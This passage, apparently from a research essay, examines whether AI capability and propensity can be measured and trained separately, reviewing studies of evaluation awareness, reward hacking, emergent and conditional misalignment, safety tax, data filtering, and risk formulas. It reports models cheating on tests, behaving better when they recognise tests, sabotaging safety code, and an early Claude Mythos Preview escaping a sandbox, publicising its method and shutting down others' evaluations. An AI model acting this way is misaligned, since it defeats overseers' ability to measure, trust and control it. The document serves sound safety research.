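A calculation with invented rates of misbehaviour shows what such a rise can do to a propensity score. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of runs when it does not recognise a test and in 2% when it does. If it recognises 2% of the tests, the measured rate is

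0.98 × 10% + 0.02 × 2% = 9.8%.

If the model recognises 20.6% of the tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour falls to 8.4%. It seems to have improved by about a seventh, although it would still misbehave in 10% of cases outside the tests.

The true effect could be larger, because researchers usually count only the runs in which a model writes that it may be in a test. Tests could also overstate how often a model attacks real targets. Astra sometimes gave signs of a simulation as a reason for attacking, presumably because an attack in a simulation harms nobody.

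Evaluation awareness has remained a concern with 2026 models. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in Sol, including reasoning about the test environment. After reviewing Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) recommended a deeper investigation of evaluation awareness and of misaligned reasoning that a model disguises.

A good result can be a reason for concern if the model is capable enough to hide its misbehaviour. Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour in fairly obvious ways, which METR took as a reassuring sign that OpenAI could catch worse tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. METR added that it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer problems, because they could have learned to avoid detection.

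This is a reasonable warning, but METR's reassurance is weaker than it sounds. Catching open misbehaviour is only limited evidence that the same monitoring would catch a model that was hiding its behaviour well.

### The argument against separate measurement

Evaluators often measure capability alone. For instance, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks over 10 working days, to judge how far the model might speed up AI research, and said that its summary did not attempt to assess the model's alignment. The problems above suggest an argument that nobody can fully separate the two kinds of measurement:

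1. A capability test records what a model does in the test.
2. What it does depends on its ability and on whether it is trying to do the intended task.
3. To infer its ability from its score, testers must therefore assume something about its behaviour.
4. They get their evidence about its behaviour from propensity tests.
5. What it does in a propensity test depends partly on its abilities, including its ability to recognise a test.
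6. To infer its propensity from that test, testers must therefore assume something about its abilities.

If all six statements are true, each kind of test relies on the other. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that this is a problem even in principle, because complete knowledge of an agent's behaviour is not enough to determine both its goal and its competence.

Statements 1 and 2 are hard to deny. Statement 3 is true mainly of low scores, because success without cheating shows ability whether or not the model usually tries. The argument therefore casts much more doubt on claims that a model *cannot* do something than on claims that it can. The argument from inability depends on "cannot" claims.

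Statement 5 matters more for more capable models. A small model that cannot follow a page of instructions is unlikely to recognise a subtle test and adjust its answers. Testers can reasonably assume that its failures mostly reflect a real lack of ability, but they cannot assume the same of its successors.

Statement 4 is the easiest to dispute. Propensity tests are one source of evidence about whether a model is trying, but testers can also fine-tune the model, observe it in real use and examine its reasoning or internal activity. The weaknesses of these methods are not all the same, so the argument does not show that measurement is unavoidably circular. Fine-tuning can change how the model approaches a task, so testers do not need to know beforehand whether it was trying.

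### Evidence from outside the test

More realistic test settings would make statement 5 less of a problem. For example, OpenAI's simulation is based on its own internal coding tasks, so a model has fewer artificial details to notice. But if a setting is realistic because it is connected to real systems, the test itself can do harm. The AISI exercise in which Mythos 5 tried to attack outsiders had this problem, as did the OpenAI test that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. A sealed simulation is safer but gives the model more chances to notice that it is a simulation.

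Ordinary use offers the most realistic evidence. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete real research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These rates suggest a 50% horizon of at most about four hours. That is well below the lowest figure for Sol, even though OpenAI had released the more capable Astra by October.

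The difference does not mean that METR's tests exaggerated Sol's ability. METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, while real research depends on knowledge of earlier work and on decisions nobody has written down. Success also ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some of the code that runs finished models. In real use, agents work with whatever instructions and tools staff give them, so they may achieve less than they could.

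Deployment can also provide evidence about behaviour. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by misaligned actions of Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. METR said it was more confident in this conclusion because the public had already been using the model for weeks without major incidents.

A record of use without incidents can rule out frequent misbehaviour but not rare misbehaviour. If a million independent uses produce no incident, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in a million, at 95% confidence. At 100 million uses a month, that would be about 300 incidents. The calculation also assumes that somebody would notice each incident, and that ordinary users give the model the same opportunities to misbehave as the situations that worry researchers. Few ordinary users give a model the chance to sabotage an AI company, for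 example.

Evidence from inside the model could help researchers detect behaviour that is too rare or too well hidden to show up in use. They might find internal activity associated with recognising a test, suppress it and see whether the model behaves differently. They would have to check that they had found the right activity and that suppressing it had not damaged other abilities. Finding the right activity is difficult. In Arghal and colleagues' maze experiments, for example, a probe found information about the goal that did not clearly control the model's moves.

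A model's written reasoning is easier to read than its internal activity, and it helped METR look for sandbagging in GPT-5 and examine Sol. The value of this reasoning depends on how the developer trained the model. METR praised OpenAI for not penalising Sol during training for what it wrote in its reasoning. If OpenAI had done so, Sol might have kept cheating but learned not to mention it.

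## Whether training can change one without the other

A developer that catches a model cheating on programming tests will want to remove the cheating and keep the programming skill. Correlations across models cannot show whether training can do this. The relevant evidence comes from experiments in which researchers train a model to change one thing and then check whether anything else changed.

### The orthogonality thesis

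Philosophers considered a more abstract version of the question first. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Nick Bostrom proposed the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and "intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and finding the means to an end. On this view, a superintelligent system could have calculating the digits of pi as its only final goal.

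The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. Bostrom points out that a very simple mind might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and that an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long if it could modify itself.

Some philosophers object that moral truths exist and that anyone who properly understands them will want to act on them. If so, a sufficiently intelligent system would discover that cruelty is wrong and stop wanting to be cruel. Bostrom replies that his thesis is about skill, not rationality in a fuller sense that might include responding to moral reasons. A system that ignored those reasons might count as irrational but could still plan well enough to be dangerous.

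The reply succeeds partly because it relies on a narrow definition of intelligence. But the objector still has to show that skill at planning comes with moral motivation. Current AI systems provide a little evidence that it doesn't, since Mythos 5 continued a simulated attack that it described as harmful when asked.

The thesis is about which combinations of skills and goals are possible, not which ones training tends to produce. It could be true even if every current training method changed the two together.

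### Rewarding a model for cheating

In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of how training a model on programming can affect its other behaviour. They first told a pretrained model about several ways to cheat on automatic tests of code, using the prompt for some versions of the model and training on synthetic documents, such as invented blog posts, for others. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on programming tasks that Anthropic had used to train its own models, choosing tasks on which the cheats worked.

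Once the model learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in ways nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on an AI safety project's code, it tried to sabotage the project in 12% of runs.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) summarises how well Anthropic's remedies worked. Ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on tests in which the model acted as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable, a method called *inoculation prompting*, reduced misalignment by 75 to 90%. The model still learns to cheat, but it has less reason to associate cheating with being a bad assistant.

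Anthropic's models and training tasks are private, so AISI researchers repeated the study with public ones in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026). They used four models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families, with 7 to 120 billion parameters. When the prompt described the cheats and told the models not to use them, all four still learned to cheat under most of the training settings tried. Wider misalignment appeared much less consistently.

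In one of the worst cases, a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model that had learned about the cheats from synthetic documents gave misaligned responses 12.8% of the time, averaged over six tests. More than four-fifths of that average came from a single test, in which the model could frame a colleague and did so in 65% of runs. After a second training run that differed only in its random seed, the model framed the colleague in 39% of runs. The largest GPT-OSS model showed little increase in misalignment when its prompt included the information about the cheats, and in another version of the experiment it became significantly less misaligned.

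Two of the four models became more misaligned after training on the synthetic documents, before any reinforcement learning, although Anthropic had found no such effect. Golechha and colleagues therefore can't attribute all the misalignment in those two models to rewarded cheating.

An OpenAI experiment comes closer to isolating the cause. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) compared two copies of a model from the o3-mini family trained on the same programming tasks. One was trained with a weak grader that overlooked tampering with the tests, and by the end it cheated about 80% of the time. The other was trained with a strict grader and hardly ever cheated.

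Neither copy gave malicious answers on the researchers' main test of misalignment. But the cheating copy became more likely to answer questions as if it had used tools it did not have, while the other copy became less likely to do so. The cheating copy also became more likely to remove safety checks. Both copies practised the same programming tasks, so the practice cannot explain the difference, but the reward for cheating probably does.

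This result is encouraging for separation because it suggests that, with a good enough grader, a developer can improve a model's programming without making it more deceptive. But good graders are harder to build for more difficult tasks, and a bad one can also make a model's abilities harder to see. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that models able to solve mathematical problems honestly switched to easier exploits during training.

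### Narrow training with broad effects

Unwanted behaviour can also spread when the training examples contain no cheating on tests. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code containing a security hole that the assistant did not mention. The resulting model gave misaligned answers, including praise for Nazis and dangerous medical advice, to questions unrelated to code.

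The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on the main set of questions, and about 65% when the researchers changed the prompts to resemble programming tasks. The original GPT-4o gave essentially none. Betley and colleagues call this spread from a narrow task to general misbehaviour *emergent misalignment*.

Another model was trained on the same insecure code, but in its examples the user asked for the code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. That model seemed to behave normally on other questions. Both models learned to write the same code, so the difference in their behaviour must depend on what the examples implied about the assistant. Giving someone unsafe code without telling them suggests malice or carelessness, while giving it to a teacher who asked for it does not.

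Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that training a model on bad advice has the same effect as training it on bad code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and every set produced broad misalignment. A model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly.

To find out why, the researchers used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features. The feature that most controlled the misalignment responded strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. This suggests that GPT-4o had learned to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad advice made one of the nastier ones more prominent.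 If so, the effects of the training spread beyond bad advice because the character has other habits too.

It is less certain that this kind of training leaves capability unchanged. Graham and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code and found that it had also become worse at school mathematics. Some misaligned models also gave incoherent answers, which Wang and colleagues had to exclude to measure misalignment separately.

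The misalignment was easy to reverse. After the OpenAI researchers trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 120 examples of secure code, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on good health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned. The quick recovery suggests that the earlier training had mostly changed which of the model's existing tendencies prevailed.

### Repairs that work only in some contexts

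In April 2026, Dubiński and colleagues showed that such repairs can be less complete than they look. They tested the repaired models on the usual questions and then on versions containing some reminder of the original bad examples. In several cases the models behaved well on the usual questions but badly on the altered ones, a pattern the researchers call *conditional misalignment*.

| Repair | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | Misaligned answers with a reminder |
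|---|---|---|
| **Mixing 20% insecure code with 80% benign conversations (GPT-4o)** | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| **Training on 10,000 benign conversations after the insecure code (GPT-4o)** | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| **Having users ask for the insecure code for teaching (GPT-4.1)** | Near 0% | 7.1% |

In the first two rows, the reminder was an instruction to put the answer in a short Python template. In the third, the user claimed to be preparing class materials. So insecure code for teaching did partly affect the model that had seemed unaffected, although GPT-4o hardly showed the effect.

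Mixing in benign data left a great deal of misalignment that the reminder could still trigger, while later training on benign data left very little. The remaining 0.41% would still matter to a developer, because a model with millions of users would receive many prompts that resemble code.

In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The trained model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary prompts, including one from someone bored on a road trip. When the person was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. The model did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, so there was no sign of a general loss of ability that might have alerted a developer.

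Models trained with inoculation prompting could also still show the unwanted behaviour when a prompt resembled the training instruction. Without inoculation, a GPT-4.1 model trained on facts from Hitler's biography identified itself as Hitler in 31% of answers when the question had the same format as in training. Adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training almost eliminated this in nine of ten training runs. But when those models received the same instruction in the test, they identified themselves as Hitler nearly every time. An instruction *never* to adopt an unexpected character also produced the behaviour in a substantial share of answers.

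These experiments appear to conflict with Anthropic's success with the same method. The results may differ partly because Anthropic's model learned from its own attempts and reasoned before answering. Dubiński and colleagues tested these two features separately. They trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that made this acceptable. When the test repeated the instruction, the model gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if the training answers came from another model, and 11.6% if they came from GPT-4.1 itself. In a similar experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 3.1% after training on answers that included the reasoning behind them, compared with 18.4% in an earlier experiment without reasoning. Anthropic also tested its model without the training instruction, so its figures do not measure the effect of repeating it.

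Conditional misalignment, where a model misbehaves only in certain situations, complicates efforts to change behaviour without changing capability. A developer might believe it has made a model less prone to misbehave when it has mainly narrowed the situations in which the model does so. A developer that didn't know which bad examples were in the training data would struggle to guess which reminders of them to include in its tests.

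### What safety training costs

Training meant to improve behaviour can also reduce capability, a loss researchers call the *alignment tax* or *safety tax*. Dung and Mai (2025) explain in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that the more a safety method reduces performance, the stronger a developer's incentive to do without it. For example, building only systems as weak as those of 2010 would prevent AI catastrophes, but few developers would agree to it.

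Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of making chatbots helpful and harmless, provided early evidence. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Lin and colleagues found this training made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering general questions.

Safety training can reduce capability more in models that reason at length before answering. *Safety Tax* (2025) found that training models to reason made them better at reasoning but less safe. Further training on examples of direct refusals restored much of their safety, but lowered two models' accuracy on reasoning problems by about 15 percentage points. Training on SafeChain, a different safety dataset, reduced accuracy less but also improved safety less.

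A model may become less accurate after safety training without losing ability. For example, a model that has learned to refuse quickly might also stop reasoning too early on a mathematical problem it could solve. Briefly retraining it on such problems, which the Codex criterion allows, could show whether it still has the ability.

Dung and Mai point out that a model fresh from pretraining is often erratic and bad at following instructions, so learning from human feedback makes it more useful as well as less harmful. Most of this benefit is not an increase in capability because, they say, in the usual sequence of training a model learns most of its capabilities during pretraining, and alignment training mainly elicits them.

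Several methods are meant to keep safety training from weakening a model's reasoning. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) mentions one that freezes the parts of a model most important for reasoning while safety training changes the rest. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead train for safety and reasoning together and correct any training step that would make reasoning worse.

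Their method treats each training step as a direction in which to change the model's weights. Let s be the change that would most improve safety and r the change that would most improve reasoning. If the two conflict, their inner product s·r is negative. The method then replaces s with

s′ = s − (s·r / ‖r‖²) r,

which removes the part of the safety change that works against reasoning. If they do not conflict, s stays as it is.

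Suppose a model had only two weights. Raising the first by 2 and lowering the second by 1 would improve safety, so s = (2, −1). Raising the second by 1 would improve reasoning, so r = (0, 1). Their inner product is −1, and the formula gives s′ = (2, 0), which keeps the safety change to the first weight and drops the change to the second. This loses some of the safety improvement, so the method also selects reasoning problems that conflict with safety as little as possible.

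Sun and colleagues report that this improved safety without reducing general reasoning in models of 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. However, the mathematical guarantee holds only approximately, for small steps, and only for the kind of reasoning that r represents. Their overall definition of the safety tax is also generous to a method that trains reasoning at the same time:

safety tax = max(0, reasoning score before − reasoning score after).

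If a model starts at 60 and joint training brings it to 65, the tax is zero under the overall definition. But training on reasoning alone might have brought it to 70, in which case including safety lowered the final score by 5 points. The correction at each step does compare against training on reasoning alone, so the method addresses this loss even though the definition omits it.

These results make it hard to accept the 2025 survey's definition of the safety tax as something that fine-tuning on safety data "will inevitably" bring. The size of the tax depends on the data and the method, though it may still be difficult to remove completely.

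### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A more direct way to change capability is to prevent a model from learning something. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on the full data and others on data without documents that might contain knowledge relevant to biological weapons.

The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a final stage. A milder version used a small language model to recheck the flagged documents in the final stage and removed only about 5% there. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

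The researchers measured what the models knew using the biology questions from WMDP, which test related but harmless knowledge. Multiple-choice scores can be misleading, since always picking the longest of the four answers gets 46% of these questions right. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also measured the probability the models assigned to each answer without showing them the alternatives.

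On this second test the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no apparent overall loss of performance outside biology, including in general knowledge, common sense and reading.

The missing knowledge was also hard to put back. Earlier safeguards, added after training, typically failed within several hundred steps of further training. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of relevant scientific text. *Circuit breaking*, which disrupts a model's internal activity when it deals with a dangerous subject, did about as well as filtering at first, but even training on harmless text soon undid it. This would be expected if circuit breaking hides knowledge and filtering prevents it from forming.

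Filtering cannot stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When the researchers supplied a scientific abstract containing the answer to a question, the filtered models did well. Giving such a model a search tool could therefore restore the ability that filtering removed. Circuit breaking did make the models worse at using supplied information, so the two methods complement each other. No combination the researchers tested withstood both further training and supplied information.

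Other reasons for caution are that the models were small and weak by current standards, and that the researchers tested only factual knowledge, not the ability to plan or carry out an attack. They also didn't train the models as chatbots, so the experiment gives little information about whether filtering changed the models' behaviour. It shows that filtering can remove some knowledge without removing much other knowledge, which is not quite the same as changing capability without changing propensity.

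### Filtering for behaviour

Removing documents about dangerous biology may make a model ignorant of the subject, but removing toxic documents does not necessarily make a model better behaved. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which models trained on data without toxic or harmful text were sometimes easier to manipulate into bad behaviour, even after safety training. The explanation suggested in those studies is that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it.

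O'Brien and colleagues propose that this applies to propensities but not to precise knowledge. A scientific fact may appear in only a few documents, so removing those documents removes the fact. Rudeness, or a willingness to help with harmful requests, doesn't depend on such precise information. The proposal fits the results so far, but they present it as speculation.

*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026) shows that filtering training data for bad behaviour can fail. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code to make it misaligned and then had it produce sequences of numbers. They removed every sequence containing a number with an unpleasant association, such as 666 or 911. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned, even though a person checking them for bad behaviour would have found nothing to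 remove.

### Whether safety has its own place in the network

Skills and safe habits would be easier to change separately if a model stored them in different places. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024), Wei, Huang and colleagues searched chat versions of Llama 2 for weights that mattered for refusing harmful requests but little for general performance. They found that these weights made up only about 3% of the total, and that disabling them greatly weakened the models' refusals but only mildly damaged their other abilities.

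In *Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct* (2025), Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues studied whether some directions of change in a model's weights during fine-tuning affect safety alone. They found that the directions that strengthened safe behaviour also strengthened useful behaviour, and that harmful and harmless prompts produced overlapping patterns of internal activity. They concluded that safety is closely entangled with what the model learns in general.

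The two results are compatible because disabling a behaviour only requires damaging one part it depends on, while building it requires all of them. Cutting a car's brake cable disables the brakes but not the engine, even though braking also depends on the wheels and tyres, which the car needs for driving. Similarly, a few weights may be necessary for refusals without containing everything that refusing requires, such as understanding the request. Wei and colleagues also chose weights that had little effect on general performance, so it isn't surprising that disabling them did little harm to it.

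Their further results also suggest that safe behaviour does not depend only on that 3% of weights. Even with those weights protected from change, further fine-tuning could still undermine the models' safety.

The OpenAI experiments with the "toxic" feature offer a partial exception, since changing one direction in a model's internal activity had a large effect on misalignment. But the direction also affected other behaviour. Changing it too much made the models incoherent, so the researchers had to limit the change to keep incoherent answers to no more than 10%.

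### Which changes come closest to changing one alone

Filtering the training data comes closest to changing capability alone, provided the dangerous ability depends on specific facts that appear in few documents. Parts of biology seem to meet this condition. General skills such as planning and programming do not, because nearly all the training data that teaches them is harmless and useful.

The best evidence that training can change behaviour without changing capability comes from changing what training rewards or implies while keeping the tasks the same. When OpenAI trained a model on the same programming tasks with a stricter grader, the model did not learn to cheat. Inoculation prompting reduced the spread of misbehaviour in Anthropic's model, although the model still learned to cheat. Brief training on good examples can also change behaviour greatly, with little sign of lost ability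 in tests so far. Developers should still check the change with prompts that resemble the original bad data.

Hacking is a difficult case for both approaches. Finding a security hole to repair it takes much the same knowledge as finding one to break in, so a developer cannot filter out the second skill and keep the first. A developer that wants a model to be good at securing software has to accept much of the dangerous ability and rely on the model's behaviour and outside safeguards to prevent harm.

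## Combining capability and behaviour in one estimate of risk

A developer that leaves a dangerous ability in place and relies on good behaviour needs to know whether the behaviour is good enough. The answer depends on how often the model still misbehaves and how much damage it can do when that happens. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them:

risk = number of uses × rate of seriously unintended acts × expected harm per act.

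The rate describes the model's behaviour. The harm per act depends mostly on the model's capability and affordances, and partly on how quickly people notice and repair the damage. Risk here means the total expected harm, in any suitable unit, such as thousands of pounds of damage.

In this invented example, a developer replaces a model with a more capable and better-behaved one:

| | Older model | Newer model |
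|---|---|---|
| **Uses** | 1 million | 1 million |
| **Seriously unintended acts per million uses** | 10 | 2 |
| **Expected harm per act** | 1 | 20 |
| **Risk** | 10 | 40 |

The newer model misbehaves a fifth as often, but the risk is four times as high because each act does 20 times as much harm. To keep the risk at 10, the developer would have had to cut the rate to 0.5 per million. If people also used the newer model three times as much, its risk would be 120, and the rate would have to fall to about 0.17 per million to bring the risk back to 10.

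### Dividing the increase

One way to estimate how much capability contributed to the increase of 30, and how much better behaviour offset, is to imagine the two changes happening one after the other. However, the answer then depends on which change comes first.

| Order | Effect of greater capability | Effect of better behaviour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability changes first** | +190 | −160 | +30 |
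| **Behaviour changes first** | +38 | −8 | +30 |
| **Average of the two orders** | +114 | −84 | +30 |

If capability changes first, all ten acts do 20 units of harm each and the risk rises to 200. Better behaviour then prevents eight of these acts, lowering the risk by 160. If behaviour changes first, it prevents eight acts that would each have done only 1 unit of harm. Greater capability then makes the two remaining acts more harmful, raising the risk by 38.

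The disagreement concerns the eight prevented acts. They would have done 8 units of harm with the old capability and 160 with the new, and the difference of 152 exists only because both capability and behaviour changed. Averaging over the two orders in which the changes can be applied splits this difference equally between them. Järviniemi and colleagues used the same kind of average to measure how much strategic factors explained. An equal split is a reasonable convention, but no fact about the models makes it the correct one.

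Whichever change is counted first, greater capability raised the risk and better behaviour lowered it. The purpose of the calculation can settle the order. Suppose safety training caused the whole improvement in behaviour, and the developer wants to know how much it reduced the newer model's risk. The relevant comparison is between that model with and without the training, which gives a reduction of 160.

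Taking logarithms removes the problem of order, because it turns multiplication into addition:

log₂(risk) = log₂(uses) + log₂(rate) + log₂(harm per act).

A base-2 logarithm counts doublings. Harm per act doubled 4.32 times and the rate halved 2.32 times, so the risk doubled twice. Multiplying the harm per act by 20 adds 4.32 doublings to the risk, whatever the rate is.

This divides the change exactly between the factors in the formula, but not necessarily between capability and safety training. Suppose the extra capability alone would have raised the rate from 10 to 15 per million, because the model found more ways to cheat, and safety training then lowered it to 2. Capability would account for about 4.9 doublings instead of 4.3, and training for 2.9 halvings instead of 2.3. Extra capability could also lower the rate, since a more capable model may misunderstand fewer requests. Logarithms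 separate capability from behaviour exactly only if neither influences the other, and training experiments give reason to doubt that.

### Misuse as a second path

The formula so far leaves out harm that people cause on purpose. Misuse needs its own terms:

risk from misuse = malicious attempts × share that get past safeguards × expected harm per attempt that gets past.

The next table adds misuse to the example, again with invented figures for a million uses.

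| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| **Malicious attempts** | 100 | 100 |
| **Share that get past safeguards** | 10% | 5% |
| **Expected harm per attempt that gets past** | 1 | 10 |
| **Risk from misuse** | 10 | 50 |
| **Risk from unintended acts** | 10 | 40 |
| **Total risk** | 20 | 90 |

Even if the developer eliminated every unintended act in the second row from the bottom, a risk of 50 would remain. Logarithms also no longer split the total into separate parts, because the logarithm of a sum is not the sum of the logarithms. A successful jailbreak is both misuse and unintended behaviour, so anyone using these formulas has to count it as only one of the two.

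Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, object to putting all the causes of catastrophe into one universal equation. They treat misalignment, misuse, organisational failure and competition between developers as separate pathways that may need different safeguards. For example, a person can do severe harm with a system that has little autonomy, but a formula that multiplied capability by autonomy would rate that system as low risk. Calculating a separate product for each pathway and adding the results avoids this mistake.

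The pathways can still affect one another. A failure inside a company can weaken its protection against misuse without any change in the model's abilities or training. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview ran for about two weeks on an access path without the classifiers that block dangerous biological requests. During that time, a malicious request on that path would have been more likely to succeed.

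### Three ways capability can raise the risk

In the first example, capability affected only the harm per act. *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives three reasons why risk grows with capability. Together, these reasons involve every part of the formula.

| Reason | How it works | Part of the formula |
|---|---|---|
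| **Severe misalignment becomes more likely** | Models do more reasoning that developers cannot read, and more of their training involves long tasks | Rate |
| **People use AI more and give it more access** | Models run with little supervision, on a large scale and in more important roles | Number of uses, harm per act |
| **Models become better at causing harm** | They could sabotage security or safety research, escape their developer's control or gain power | Harm per act |

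Severe misalignment here means that a model strategically deceives its developers and works against them. A model that can plan without writing its reasoning down is more likely to develop this kind of misalignment without anyone detecting it and training it out.

The reasons match the formula only approximately. Wider access can raise the rate as well as the harm, because a model that controls more systems has more chances to misbehave in each use. Skill affects the harm per act partly by changing the chance of success, since a failed attempt at sabotage may do no damage. If an advance in capability doubled all three factors, the risk would rise eightfold. The author expects risk to grow rapidly around the time when AI can replace a large share of human intellectual work.

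The author also gives rough personal guesses of the risk, assuming that the developer makes no special effort against hidden misalignment. AI systems that speed up AI research and development threefold would pose a risk about as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI takeover, in which AI systems gain power over the world. The guess is 5% for systems that speed it up tenfold and 25% for systems just capable of automating it completely. The author calls these figures very uncertain and sensitive to the details of the systems. They illustrate the argument but do not test it, because they are not based on measured rates or harms.

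The author thinks severe misalignment will probably become plausible well before models have enough skill and access to make the total risk large, but is less confident of this if models continue to write out their reasoning in a form people can follow. In that case, it might become plausible only once models are already very capable and widely used.

The claim that misalignment itself becomes more likely is the easiest to dispute. Sienicki and Sienicki discuss the argument that a capable system might seek resources or control because these would help it achieve almost any goal. They point out that this does not mean every capable system must seek power or resist intervention. Whether one does depends on its objectives and constraints. Developers also choose how much access to give a model, although they have a strong incentive to give a capable model more because it is useful.

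Greater capability can also help people defend against misbehaviour. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, the company increasingly uses this model to look for weaknesses in the isolated environments that contain its AI systems. Repairing those weaknesses makes a harmful attempt less likely to succeed. Anthropic acknowledges that the benefit also depends on the model's behaviour, because a misaligned model could deliberately overlook some weaknesses.

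### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes a real case like the first example. Anthropic called the model the best-aligned it had released, by a significant margin, on essentially every dimension it could measure. It also said that the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released.

Anthropic compared the model to an experienced mountain guide. Such a guide may be more careful than a novice but still put clients in greater danger, because people hire experienced guides for harder climbs and follow them to more remote places. It gave three reasons why the same could be true of Mythos Preview:

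- A misaligned act can do more harm, especially because the model is so skilled at cybersecurity.
- The model often solves problems in ways that are less intuitive to ordinary users, so they may not notice when something is wrong.
- Because the model usually works well, people have an incentive to give it more access and supervise it less closely.

All three concern how much harm the model could do, how much people use it or how soon they would notice a problem. None matches Redwood Research's claim that severe misalignment becomes more likely. In tests that isolated propensities and decisions, Anthropic found that every version of Mythos Preview it had used seemed less risky than recent models such as Claude Opus 4.6. It attributed the increased risk to new abilities and uses, not to worse alignment.

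An incident with an early version shows why a rare failure by this model can matter. During a test, a simulated user told the model to try to escape from a secured computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model got broad internet access and emailed the researcher. Without being asked, it then posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites. A less capable model might have been just as willing to post such details, but it would have had no successful escape to describe.

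Other incidents required less skill. A researcher asked an early version to stop one evaluation, and it shut down all similar evaluations that anyone was running, despite specific warnings to be careful.

### What the measured rates mean

Anthropic published several figures for how often early versions of Mythos Preview tried to hide what they had done. The card and the risk report describe them differently.

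| What Anthropic counted | Reported rate | Equivalent per million |
|---|---|---|
| **Breaking a rule, apparently knowingly, and trying to conceal it during internal testing** | Below 0.001% of interactions | Below 10 |
| **Clear cover-ups found by automated monitoring** | Below one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, its programming tool | Below 1 |
| **Dishonesty about unwanted workarounds, or attempts to make them harder to notice** | Below 0.0002% of completions | Below 2 |

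None of these figures is the rate required in the formula. They are upper limits, use different units of activity, and count only concealment, not all seriously unintended acts. They would not include a model that openly shut down everyone's evaluations. Anthropic also reported a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all involving early versions. Converting that count to a rate would require knowing how often staff had used the model.

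After changing the training, Anthropic found no clear cover-ups by the final version. It still took reckless shortcuts in many less serious situations.

Two outside tests gave less favourable results. Andon Labs told models to maximise profits in a simulated business competition, and an early version of Mythos Preview was substantially more aggressive than Claude Opus 4.6. Another partner gave models an AI research project that already contained small acts of sabotage, and an early version of Mythos Preview was more than twice as likely as Opus 4.6 to continue the sabotage. Both tests were artificial, but they show that behaviour had not improved in every situation.

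Anthropic's evidence supports the conclusion that capability and wider use raised the risk while better behaviour lowered it. Even if the average rate of misbehaviour fell, these figures are not enough to calculate how much of the added risk came from capability. Giving each factor a percentage would require measuring the harm and choosing a rule for dividing the change in risk between the factors.

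### From attempts to a verdict

Anthropic's risk report covers only misaligned acts by the model, not deliberate misuse or honest mistakes. It divides the risk into the chance that the model attempts something harmful and the chance that the attempt succeeds despite monitoring and security. Anthropic concluded that the overall risk was "very low, but higher than for previous models". The same division helps interpret AISI's attack results.

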